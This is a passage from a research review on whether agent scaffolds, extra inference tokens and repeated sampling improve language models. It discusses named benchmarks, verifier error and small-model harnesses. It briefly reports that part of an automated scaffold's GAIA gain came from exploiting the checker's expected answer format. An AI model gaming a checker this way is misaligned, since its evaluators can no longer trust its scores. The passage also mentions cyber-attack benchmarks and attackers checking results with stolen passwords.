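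The other two benchmarks reversed the trend. ProgramBench asks an agent to rebuild an existing program from scratch so that it behaves like the original, and GitTaskBench sets practical tasks that require code from an existing repository. On ProgramBench, only the newest models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better in OpenCode. On GitTaskBench, the benefit began with Qwen3.6-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1, and weaker models got little from the elaborate scaffold. These samples had just 70 and 54 tasks, but Hu and colleagues later ran the two newest models on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. OpenCode's lead in points was then:

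| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.7 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.6 | 7.3 |

A scaffold that barely improves a strong model's performance on one kind of programming can improve it a lot on another.

Outside programming, Starace's GAIA experiment also did not show that stronger models consistently depend less on their scaffold. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) found that MiniMax-M2.7 scored between 56.1% and 58.1% on research tasks with every scaffold. The choice of scaffold mattered more for the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 62.2% with Claude Code, 64.6% with another feature-rich scaffold and highest with a minimal one.

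*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models in four general scaffolds on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. Claude Opus 5 solved 30% in its worst scaffold and 57% in its best, the widest range of the five. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the weakest model, ranged only from 3% to 10%. The two ranges are about equal on the S-curve's scale, so Claude Opus 5 may not be unusually sensitive to its scaffold, despite its wider range in percentage points.

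Opus got its lowest score in Pi, a lean scaffold whose shell has no default time limit, so a command that hangs can block the whole run. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most of its commands and got its best score in Pi. If hanging commands explain part of Opus's low score, that part was avoidable and is weak evidence of how much strong models gain from elaborate scaffolds.

### More work on the scaffold around one model

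To find out which parts of a scaffold help, Hu and colleagues added components to mini-swe-agent, first one at a time and then all together. Their scores on the full ProgramBench were:

| Scaffold | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 42.88 | 45.14 |
| With context compression only | 38.02 | 41.29 |
| With file tools only | 47.45 | 48.68 |
| With task-specific helper agents only | 48.79 | 49.60 |
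| With all components | 50.25 | 51.35 |
| OpenCode | 51.68 | 52.48 |
| Claude Code | 52.33 | 52.76 |

Context compression, which shortens the record of earlier work, cut the tokens read by 54% and 77%, but the agents probably lost requirements and debugging details that they needed later. The helper agents studied the original program, compared its output with the new program's and reviewed the result before submission. They seem to have helped mainly by correcting how much the model explored. In one task, Qwen ran the original program 133 times in mini-swe-agent and passed 25% of the tests. With all components, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. In another task, it ran the original only 3 times in mini-swe-agent and passed 62%. Increasing this to 45 runs raised the result to 75%.

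The helper agents alone raised Qwen's score by 5.9 points. Using the full set of components added another 1.5, and replacing that set with Claude Code added 2.1 more, for a total of 9.5. The smaller later gains may not reflect diminishing returns, because the full set included context compression and a group of general-purpose helpers, each of which lowered the score when used alone. A combination of only the useful parts might have beaten Claude Code, but Hu and colleagues didn't test one. They also designed the best component for this particular kind of task, so a general-purpose scaffold might not get the same benefit.

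Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, built a longer series of scaffolds around one model, GLM 5.2, with equal hardware and time limits. They used MLE-bench, in which agents enter past machine-learning competitions and can win medals. In the simplest scaffold, the model wrote a complete program in a chat reply and received the error message if the program crashed. Giving the model a shell and files, so that it could inspect the data and run its own code, helped far more than any other addition.

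They then tried four methods of searching through candidate solutions for 24 hours, and none was significantly better than another. A single long session, in which the model received a prompt to continue whenever it stopped, won more medals than any of the four. Adding helper agents or parallel copies to that session did not help significantly. When the parallel copies could also send each other messages, the medal rate fell from 56% to 33%.

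Brilliantov and colleagues also compared the single session with four published scaffolds built for this kind of work. With GLM 5.2, the single session won medals in 62.5% of 30 competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best published scaffold. One of the four beat the single session, but only with the much smaller Gemma 4 31B. This fits the idea that weaker models gain more from scaffolding, although the confidence intervals overlap.

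The experiment could have missed moderate gains, since the 95% confidence interval around the single session's 56% runs from 48% to 63%. For the tests of helpers and parallel copies, Brilliantov and colleagues also removed competitions that the stronger Kimi K3 could not solve, where a better scaffold might have helped most. Their results suggest there is still some room for improvement in how the agent chooses among its answers. When it made many independent attempts, the submission it picked ranked on average 6.8 percentile points below its best one.

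In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier (2026) looked for gains from ordinary product development by testing 35 successive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code with the same model on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Scores did not improve significantly across the releases. With 50 tasks, however, each score has a standard error of up to 7 points, so the test could have missed a slow improvement.

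### Letting a model improve the scaffold

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessX*, automated the work. Claude Opus 4.6 read the logs of another model's attempts and proposed changes to its prompts, tools, memory and control software. A fixed rule rejected any change that broke a task the model had already solved. This continued for up to 15 rounds, with two attempts per task in each round and either success counting. The table gives the starting score and the best score for each model, in percent:

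| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 53.0 → 97.0 | 76.9 → 97.8 | 83.6 → 94.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 36.0 → 49.0 | 55.0 → 73.0 | 60.0 → 76.0 |
| GAIA | 20.3 → 37.4 | 73.8 → 73.8 | 73.8 → 83.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (55 bugs) | 23.6 → 41.8 | 45.5 → 63.6 | 76.4 → 87.3 |
| τ³-Bench (customer service) | 93.5 → 94.6 | 76.2 → 90.7 | 89.6 → 95.0 |

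Fourteen of the 15 combinations improved, and the average gain was 14.5 points. *HarnessX* emphasises that the weakest model, Qwen3.5-9B, gained the most, up to 44 points. That is true on ALFWorld and GAIA, but Qwen tied with GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified and gained the least on WebShop. On τ³-Bench, Qwen started with the highest score and hardly improved. Even on ALFWorld, the new scaffolds removed about 94% of Qwen's failures and 90% of GPT-5.4's, so Qwen gained twice as many points mainly because it started with twice as many failures.

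Each model got its own scaffold, so these results don't cleanly test whether strong models gain less. A stronger model also wrote those scaffolds, so they may have contained knowledge that Qwen lacked. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 began level on GAIA, but GPT-5.4 began 31 points behind on SWE-bench Verified, probably because its starting scaffold suited it badly there. If so, some of its 18-point gain on that benchmark only recovered performance that a competent starting scaffold would not have lost.

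Gains shrank in later rounds. On SWE-bench Verified, all three models reached their best score by the third round. With Sonnet on ALFWorld, the changes in rounds 4 to 7 were mostly to prompts and added less than one point per round. Opus predicted which tasks each change would fix, and the share of those predictions that came true fell from 80% in round 3 to zero in round 7.

A flat curve can also reflect a poor search method rather than a lack of room for improvement. GPT-5.4 never rose above its starting score of 73.8% on GAIA, and by the last round it had dropped to 49.5%. Changes that helped with some questions made others less reliable, and the rule for accepting changes often didn't catch this because it required only one success in two attempts. When Chen and colleagues then let the system keep several versions of the scaffold and send each question to the version with the best record,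 the score rose to 87.4%.

It is unclear how much of the extra 13.6 points would carry over to new questions. Chen and colleagues report the best rounds on the same tasks they used for tuning, with no separate test set, and the system used earlier results to choose the version for each question. In another GAIA run, part of the improvement from one change came from exploiting the answer format the checker expected.

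### How training absorbs the gains

Developers now train models to do much of what scaffolds once did, which Guo and colleagues call *internalisation*. This training is largely reinforcement learning in environments where the model can act and see the results.

Brilliantov and colleagues saw in their logs that the model divided its effort among data preparation, model design and training early in the long session. Towards the end, it turned to combining models and other ways to raise the score. The model organised this search by itself, whereas some published scaffolds impose a search structure.

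Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-to-Self*, tracked absorption during training. They used reinforcement learning to train a model that answers questions about images and can call visual tools. Along the way they measured

benefit of the tools = accuracy with tools − accuracy without tools

The benefit of tools peaked at 6.4 percentage points after 125 training steps, then fell to 3.6 points. Overall performance was still improving when the benefit began to fall, so Cui and colleagues infer that the model was learning to do part of the tools' work itself. This inference is reasonable but not certain for the whole period, because performance with tools also declined later in training.

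A second measurement by Cui and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They took questions that the original model got wrong without a tool and right with one, and counted how many the tool-trained model could answer without tools but a model trained without tools could not. The share reached about 19% and later fell to 14%. But it stayed near 2% for questions that depended on fine details lost when the software prepared the image for the model. With higher-resolution versions of those images, the model learned to answer these questions without tools almost as easily as the others.

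Training can therefore replace a tool that processes information the model already has, but not one that supplies missing information. Prompts that only guide the model's reasoning should therefore become less useful over time, while search engines and test results should keep much of their value. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) similarly predicts that stronger models will make detailed instructions and retrieval tricks unnecessary, but not all components that manage context or separate roles, and any task longer than the model's context window will still require some scaffold.

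Training can also tie a model to a particular scaffold. Li and colleagues cite an experiment that trained the same Qwen model through different scaffolds. Training added 22.6 points in Codex but only 0.6 in Qwen Code, the developer's own scaffold, perhaps because the model had already learned to work with it. In another experiment they cite, agents trained in a minimal scaffold did much worse once their tools changed. A developer's training can therefore reduce the gain from one scaffold and widen the gaps between others.

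### The declining value of prompting techniques

Prompting techniques are the oldest example of absorption. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reported that asking for intermediate steps helped only models with about 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than with a plain prompt. At that time, stronger models gained more from the technique.

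Prompting techniques that helped earlier models may not help reasoning models. *A Preliminary Study of o1 in Medicine* (2024) cites OpenAI's advice that chain-of-thought prompts and worked examples may not help o1, since it already reasons before it answers. Medprompt, a more elaborate method for medical exam questions, combines selected examples, step-by-step reasoning and a vote over several answers, each generated with the options in a different order. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) re-examined it once o1-preview was available and concluded that training had begun to build the principles behind such prompts into models.

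But the size of the decline depends heavily on the baseline. Researchers normally measure the gain from chain of thought against a "direct" answer, but many models reason in writing even when the prompt forbids it. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of direct answer. In one, they asked the model for the answer alone. In the other, they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and cut the model off after 16 tokens, which left no room to reason.

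Their most accurate model was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that they ran with its reasoning mode off. On competition mathematics, chain of thought improved it by only 2.7 points over the requested answers but by 16.0 over the cut-off ones. The difference arises because the model wrote a long reply to 79% of the requests for a bare answer. If long replies are about as accurate as chain-of-thought answers and short ones about as accurate as cut-off answers, then

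gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − share of long replies) × gain over cut-off answers

For Qwen4-Max this gives 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7.

The choice of baseline can reverse the trend. Across 29 open-weight models on school-level word problems, stronger models gained less from chain of thought when Ariel and colleagues compared it with requested answers, and more when they compared it with cut-off answers. Strong models still benefit from written reasoning, but telling them to reason helps much less because they do it anyway. The instruction should therefore improve only slightly on a strong model's default behaviour, but a test set-up that accidentally suppresses the reasoning can lower the model's score substantially.

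### Saturated benchmarks and familiar tasks

A shortage of unsolved benchmark tasks can't explain why gains shrank in the main results here. OpenHands' advantage also fell on the S-curve's scale, which adjusts for higher starting scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained almost nothing from OpenCode on SWE-Bench Pro, where it scored 34%. Even if about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken, the model had plenty left to solve.

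Brilliantov and colleagues repeated part of their comparison on NatureBench, which asks agents to beat the best published result on scientific research tasks. With GLM 5.2, the single session beat that result on 21.7% of the tasks, and two elaborate scaffolds beat it on 17.5% and 10.8%. With Kimi K3, the figures were 26.7%, 27.1% and 11.7%. Both models had a lot of room to improve, but neither scaffold raised the score by more than 0.4 percentage points.

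The possibility that developers have trained heavily for these benchmarks is harder to dismiss. Hu and colleagues raise it because bug fixing has had years of attention, while ProgramBench is new. Such training would explain why the same two models gained little from OpenCode on bug fixing but 7 to 9 points on ProgramBench. But ProgramBench also requires far more code and a less predictable sequence of steps, so a scaffold might help more there even after the same amount of training. Repeating the comparison after developers have trained models on tasks like ProgramBench could help separate the two explanations. If OpenCode's lead then disappeared, training would be the more likely cause.

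Heavy training for a benchmark is one way absorption happens, but it affects how far the result generalises. Training that raises a model's score in a plain scaffold can close the gap to a better scaffold without lowering the best achievable score. A small gap on bug fixing therefore doesn't imply a small gap on work that developers have not trained for. METR had the same concern about dangerous abilities in its GPT-4 experiment.

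There is fairly good evidence of diminishing returns from general-purpose scaffolding. Once a strong model has a shell, files and a loop, adding more search procedures or more agents has usually helped little. The main exception is components built for a particular task, which raised ProgramBench scores by 4 to 6 points even with the newest models. The claim that stronger models gain less is reliable only where training has already given them what the scaffold provides.

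## How far more inference compute carries a fixed model

Even a strong model in a good scaffold may run out of tokens. In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues published AISI's study of the effect of giving such a model many more. They did no training and used one ReAct scaffold throughout their main experiment, so any gain came from the extra tokens.

The main experiment covered six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks. Data AISI had already collected on two cybersecurity tests brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks. Each run could use 5 to 30 million tokens, or up to 100 million on the cybersecurity tests. When the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended if it kept submitting essentially the same answer.

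The table shows how much success rose between the usual published budget (or the top of the range, where published budgets vary) and the study's cap. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
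| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues don't define the ± ranges, which probably show how much the gain varied between models. The FrontierMath result is especially uncertain because it comes from only 12 tasks, so 11.7 points equals about 1.4 tasks. The newer models may also have seen some of those public problems in training.

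Terminal-Bench gained few points only because its usual budget was already close to the cap. For each tenfold increase in budget, it gained almost as much as FrontierMath. The small gain on SWE-Bench Pro also depends on the starting budget, since some published tests stop the agent after about 473,000 tokens. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

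### The slope at the end of the curve

To judge whether a curve had flattened, McFadyen and colleagues measured its slope at the cap:

slope = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log10(2)

y is the success rate at a given budget. The numerator is the gain from the last doubling of the budget, and dividing it by log10(2), about 0.301, converts it into percentage points per tenfold increase. If a model solves 40% of the tasks with 5 million tokens and 43% with 10 million, the slope is 3/0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. At that rate the model would need 100 million tokens to reach 53%, though the slope could well change before then.

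They counted a curve as flat if its slope was below 1, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. This test is very sensitive. With five runs on each of 100 tasks, two late successes make a curve count as rising, and on FrontierMath one is enough.

By this measure, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens. All ten were still improving at 50 million on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must break into a system and find a hidden string. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two were the oldest model, which probably lacked the ability to get further, and the newest, Mythos Preview, which levelled off after completing most of the attack. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* had found no plateau among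 seven earlier models.

On FrontierMath, the newer models were generally still improving while the two oldest had levelled off. Results on SWE-Bench Pro were mixed. On Humanity's Last Exam, only Opus 4.6 was still improving at the cap when models got no feedback on their answers. HealthBench scores were flat for every model before 16,000 tokens.

Some of the curves may be flat because the model searched poorly. Without feedback, 92% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and only 8% used up their tokens. On Terminal-Bench, about a third of runs used up their tokens. A scaffold that pushed the model towards new approaches might therefore get more out of the same token budget on SWE-Bench Pro.

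### Why newer models gain more

General-purpose scaffolds tend to help stronger models less, but extra tokens often help them more. On the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens, and this pattern held almost perfectly across the ten models in order of release. FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench showed the same tendency, though with only six models it could be chance. The other three benchmarks in this comparison showed little or no relationship between release order and gains.

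McFadyen and colleagues looked for the source of these gains task by task. Newer models solved more tasks in at least two runs on all six benchmarks, and they solved those tasks more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench. They used fewer tokens per solution on only four of the six, so better efficiency is not the main explanation.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, suggests why some models benefit more than others from extra tokens. Earlier models often lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from errors and planned long tasks badly, so extra tokens just prolonged runs that had already gone wrong. A model that can detect and correct its mistakes can use those tokens to make progress.

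Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI found that a task that takes a skilled person ten times as long needed roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens, measured by the fewest any agent had used to solve it. A small budget therefore rules out the longest tasks first, which only the newest models have a chance of finishing. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cybersecurity tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours of human work to about 14.

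### Sampling many answers

Extra compute can also pay for many separate attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.05 and k = 20, this is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With 100 attempts it is over 99%.

This formula works for a single task but not for an average over many. Suppose a model solves a tenth of the tasks half the time and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 5%, from which the formula predicts that 20 attempts per task will solve 64% of them, but they will solve only a tenth. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that putting the average into the formula always gives too high a figure when tasks differ in difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analyses data in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved a competition mathematics problem 27% of the time on average.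 The formula would give 96% within ten attempts, but the true figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Testers avoid this mistake by working out pass@k separately for each task. If c of N attempts at a task were correct, the estimate is

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of N. This is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that include a correct one. The tester then averages it over the tasks.

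With enough attempts, even very weak models can sometimes succeed. Brown and colleagues found that Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of programming-contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. But the Pythia models, which had seen less code in training, solved none even with 10,000 attempts. Repeated sampling can make rare successes usable, but it doesn't help in practice when the chance of success is close to zero.

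### When the verifier makes mistakes

Suppose again that a model has p = 0.05, and that its verifier accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the verifier accepts all 50 right answers and about 47.5 of the 950 wrong ones. The first answer it accepts is therefore right only about 51% of the time (50/97.5), however many attempts the model makes.

Iyengar gives the general formula. If the verifier accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, it accepts any given attempt with probability s = tp + f(1 − p), and the chance of ending up with a right answer after N attempts is

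(tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, which doesn't depend on N. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts any answer, which rises towards 1 as N grows. In the example, 20 attempts give a right answer about 45% of the time, compared with 64% for a perfect verifier. Unlimited attempts with the imperfect verifier give 51%.

Harder tasks need much better verifiers. If 5% of attempts are right, the verifier must accept no more than about 0.6% of wrong answers for 90% of accepted answers to be right. If only 0.1% of attempts are right, it can accept only about one wrong answer in 9,000. Making many attempts is most attractive on hard tasks, where a slightly unreliable verifier also does the most damage.

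*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested repeated sampling on short programming problems. It used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to check which accepted programs were correct. Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For some models, so few of the programs that passed were correct that even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

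In Iyengar's results, 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. This result and the previous finding can both be true, although they seem opposed, because a strong model makes far fewer mistakes even though they are harder to detect. For instance, if Vicuna-7B were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 85%, about 88% of Vicuna-7B's accepted programs would be correct, compared with about 95% of GPT-4o's.

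Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making when a wrong program that passes the tests does harm. The best number was often below ten, even if computation was free, and sometimes it was zero. Easy problems get a correct program within the first few attempts. The problems that remain are mostly hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

When there is no test to check answers, people often sample the model several times and take a vote among its answers. Bay and Yearick explain that the vote converges on the model's most common answer, usually within a few dozen attempts. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win. Selectors trained to pick the best attempt can also stop benefiting from more attempts. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning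 in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 attempts raised pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, from 60.3% to 68.9%, while the accuracy of the selected answer stayed at about 38%.

Asking several language models to judge the answers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined eight judges on mathematics problems and found that at least six of them accepted a third of the wrong answers. Using nine judgements instead of one made almost no difference there. On GPQA's science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and the extra judgements added as much as 4.8 points.

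A model can sometimes check its own work well enough to be useful. In *Blind Spots* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B made 32 attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Picking one attempt at random scored 21.6%, and picking a correct attempt whenever there was one would have scored 56.2%. When Qwen3.5-9B did the picking, it scored 35.8%, capturing 41% of the possible gain over random picking. The stronger GLM-5.2 captured 65% of that gain, so a better judge would have raised the score considerably without changing how Qwen3.5-9B produced its answers.

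### Correctness feedback

The AISI study tested the value of a perfect verifier directly. In half the runs, the software told the model whether each submission was correct (or how many points it had earned, on HealthBench). In the other half, the model learned only that its answer had been saved. The table gives the points that models gained from being allowed more than one submission:

| Benchmark | With feedback | Without feedback |
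|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.2 | 9.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16.0 | 12.7 |
| HealthBench | 15.7 | 12.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| FrontierMath | 7.5 | 5.3 |

Feedback significantly improved eventual success only on the first two benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam the models had no tools, so they had little way to tell when an answer was wrong. On Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath they could run code, which probably gave them some of the information the feedback would have provided.

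Someone asking a question that nobody has answered yet can't get this kind of feedback, so they would gain less than 25.2 points. McFadyen and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions to keep models from trying every option, but models may still be able to guess some of the remaining answers after enough rejections.

The figures without feedback are generous too, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even though the model never identified which one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. SWE-Bench Pro was the exception, because models that found a correct repair kept it. A small pilot suggested that using a language model to choose among the submissions could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

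For an attacker, the condition with feedback is often the realistic one, because the attacker can check results without an answer key. For example, they can test a stolen password by trying to log in.

### One long run or several short ones

McFadyen and colleagues gave a fixed number of tokens either to a single run or to ten runs with a tenth each, and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. Splitting the tokens raised success on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6% and on HealthBench from 50.1% to 78.4%. The gain was 6.3 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and 2.8 on both FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

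Part of the HealthBench gain is probably noise. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and its scores often differed from those of two stronger models by 0.2 or more, on a scale where 0.38 counted as a pass. The best of ten scores tends to be one that the grader set too high. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the grader's errors cancel out because they go in both directions equally often, but they cancel out only in an average. The grader for Humanity's Last Exam was much more reliable. It accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, so its errors can't explain the gain there.

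On the three benchmarks where agents work with files and code, splitting tokens across several runs helped only close to the cap, because each run first needs enough tokens to make progress. Splitting also helped newer models less, and on FrontierMath the three newest models did better with one long run.

*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) tracked four agents, including Claude Code and Codex, up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes or speeding up a program. These problems have no known best solution, but a program can score every attempt. The researchers compared solutions using Elo ratings, the chess system in which a 400-point lead means winning about 10 times out of 11.

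Independent attempts are a natural benchmark on this scale. If one side makes n attempts and the other makes m, each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first side wins with probability n/(n + m). A side with ten times as many attempts therefore wins 10 times out of 11, so every tenfold increase in compute adds exactly 400 points.

Several of the agents at first improved faster than they would have by repeatedly starting afresh, because they could build on their earlier work. By the largest budgets, all four were improving more slowly than that across the pooled problems, so starting afresh would have been a better use of the next tokens. On one packing problem, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points, equivalent to winning about 82% of the time, and beat ten short sessions by 355 points. The best human contestants in programming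 competitions kept improving for days and overtook the agents, so the agents had stopped well short of what was possible on those problems.

### Where large gains are possible and what they cost

Large gains from extra compute are most likely on tasks where the model succeeds at least occasionally and success is easy to check reliably. Formal proofs are the best fit because a proof checker does not accept wrong proofs. If it fails to confirm some correct ones, the model can try again. Breaking into computer systems and writing programs whose speed can be measured also fit well. Gains on ordinary software are less certain because they depend on how thorough the tests are. Medical advice is a poor fit, and scores on HealthBench barely rose with a larger token budget.

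Each check has to be quick because finding a rare success takes many checks. If one attempt in 1,000 is right, a program may be able to test them all within hours, but an expert who needs ten minutes for each would spend about 167 hours per success.

The tokens for a single task are fairly cheap. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and none cost as much as $60. But each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points, so each further point costs more than the last. As the budget grows, the cost per success, including failed runs, typically falls at first because very short runs rarely succeed, then rises as more of the money goes into runs that will never succeed.

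An expensive run can still cost less than hiring a person to do the same work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more because the tasks are larger from spending more relative to what a person would cost for the same task. AISI mentions a model that used up to 1 billion tokens to rebuild software, a job that would have taken an engineer weeks. At the highest price in AISI's own runs, 1 billion tokens would cost about $1,200, probably less than the engineer's wages.

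According to lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a reinforcement learning course, typical safety tests cost under $100, while a government could easily spend $10 million on inference. That is at least 100,000 times as much, or five tenfold steps. McFadyen and colleagues' curves extend at most about three tenfold steps beyond the usual budgets, so they can't show how much a fixed model would gain from spending on that scale.

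## Weak models that scaffolds did and did not rescue

Extra tokens and better scaffolds help only if the model can use them. GPT-3.5 stayed far behind GPT-4 even in METR's best scaffold, and the weakest DeepSeek model that Hu and colleagues tested gained little from OpenCode. Yet other scaffolds have raised weak models from almost nothing to respectable scores. How much a scaffold helps a weak model depends largely on why the model was failing.

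### Early failures

Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the scores of small models in 2022, probably because too many of their steps were wrong. If each of five steps has a 60% chance of being right, all five are right only 8% of the time, compared with 77% if each step has a 95% chance. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* examined 50 wrong answers from a model with 137 billion parameters. In 46% of them, the reasoning was right except for a minor mistake such as a missing step. The rest had major errors of understanding or coherence. Scaling PaLM from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters fixed many errors of both kinds. When a model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, it did about as well as with a plain prompt, so the extra tokens did not help without sound steps.

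In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that language models often could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. A model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones may change both. If it starts at 60% accuracy, and its revisions make a tenth of the right answers wrong and correct a tenth of the wrong ones, its accuracy falls to 58%. Test results or other outside feedback can prevent this by identifying which answers are wrong.

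Another experiment from 2023, STOP (Self-Taught Optimizer), gave a model a short program that used the model to improve other programs. The model then had to improve that short program. This worked with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5.

### Small models on a home computer

*Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a scaffold of the same name for models small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card. The paper compares it with three other agents on 18 tasks, using four open models with 2 to 35 billion parameters, for a total of 288 runs. In each task, such as cleaning a dataset or fixing a bug, the agent had to produce certain files, which a program scored from 0 to 1 with partial credit.

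| Scaffold | 2 billion | 4 billion | 12 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mingbird | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| goose | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| OpenCode | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| agent-mini | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.09 |

With the smallest model, 31 of the rival scaffolds' 54 runs scored zero. Although each run had at least 90 minutes, 53 ended within two, and most had barely begun the task. Goose and agent-mini started to work at 4 billion parameters, while OpenCode needed the largest model to come close to Mingbird. Agent-mini's sharp drop at 35 billion looks like a software fault, since half of its runs lasted less than about 27 seconds. The models came from different families, so size alone may not determine when a scaffold starts to work. But with a second 2-billion-parameter model, Mingbird scored 0.78 and none of the rivals scored above 0.24.

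In a later experiment, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, tested models as small as 0.75 billion parameters. They used 18 new tasks of the same kinds and five scaffolds, including pi, a minimal agent with four tools. Runs that reached the time limit scored zero.

| Scaffold | 0.75 billion | 1.9 billion | 3.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mingbird | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
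| pi | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| goose | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| OpenCode | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| mini-swe-agent | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

With the smallest model, Mingbird produced every required file in 8 of 17 usable runs and pi in 3 of 18. With the largest, Mingbird did so in 17 of 18 and pi in 13 of 18. The two experiments suggest that general-purpose scaffolds become usable at around 4 billion parameters, and that a scaffold designed for small models can lower that threshold considerably. Neither experiment tested a model without a scaffold, so they can't show how much adding one helps.

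These scores are less reliable than they look. Mingbird's average score with the smallest model was 0.66, 0.50 and 0.43 in three collections of runs, although its lead over goose stayed close to 0.5 in the two collections that included both. Wang and Huang wrote the tasks and the checks as well as Mingbird. On τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark by other researchers, Mingbird led OpenCode by 12 points with a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 41 points on Wang and Huang's own tasks. The checks were also shallow, and mostly tested whether a file or phrase was present. Two reviewers independently judged the content wrong in 8 of 34 runs with a perfect score.

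### How the runs went wrong

Some models could not write replies in the form the scaffold required. Mini-swe-agent requires a block of shell commands in every reply and stops if the model keeps leaving it out. Missing blocks ended 15 of 18 runs with each of the two smallest models and 16 with the largest, but none with the 3.7-billion-parameter model, which came from a different family. A model's ability to follow the format evidently depends on its training as well as its size.

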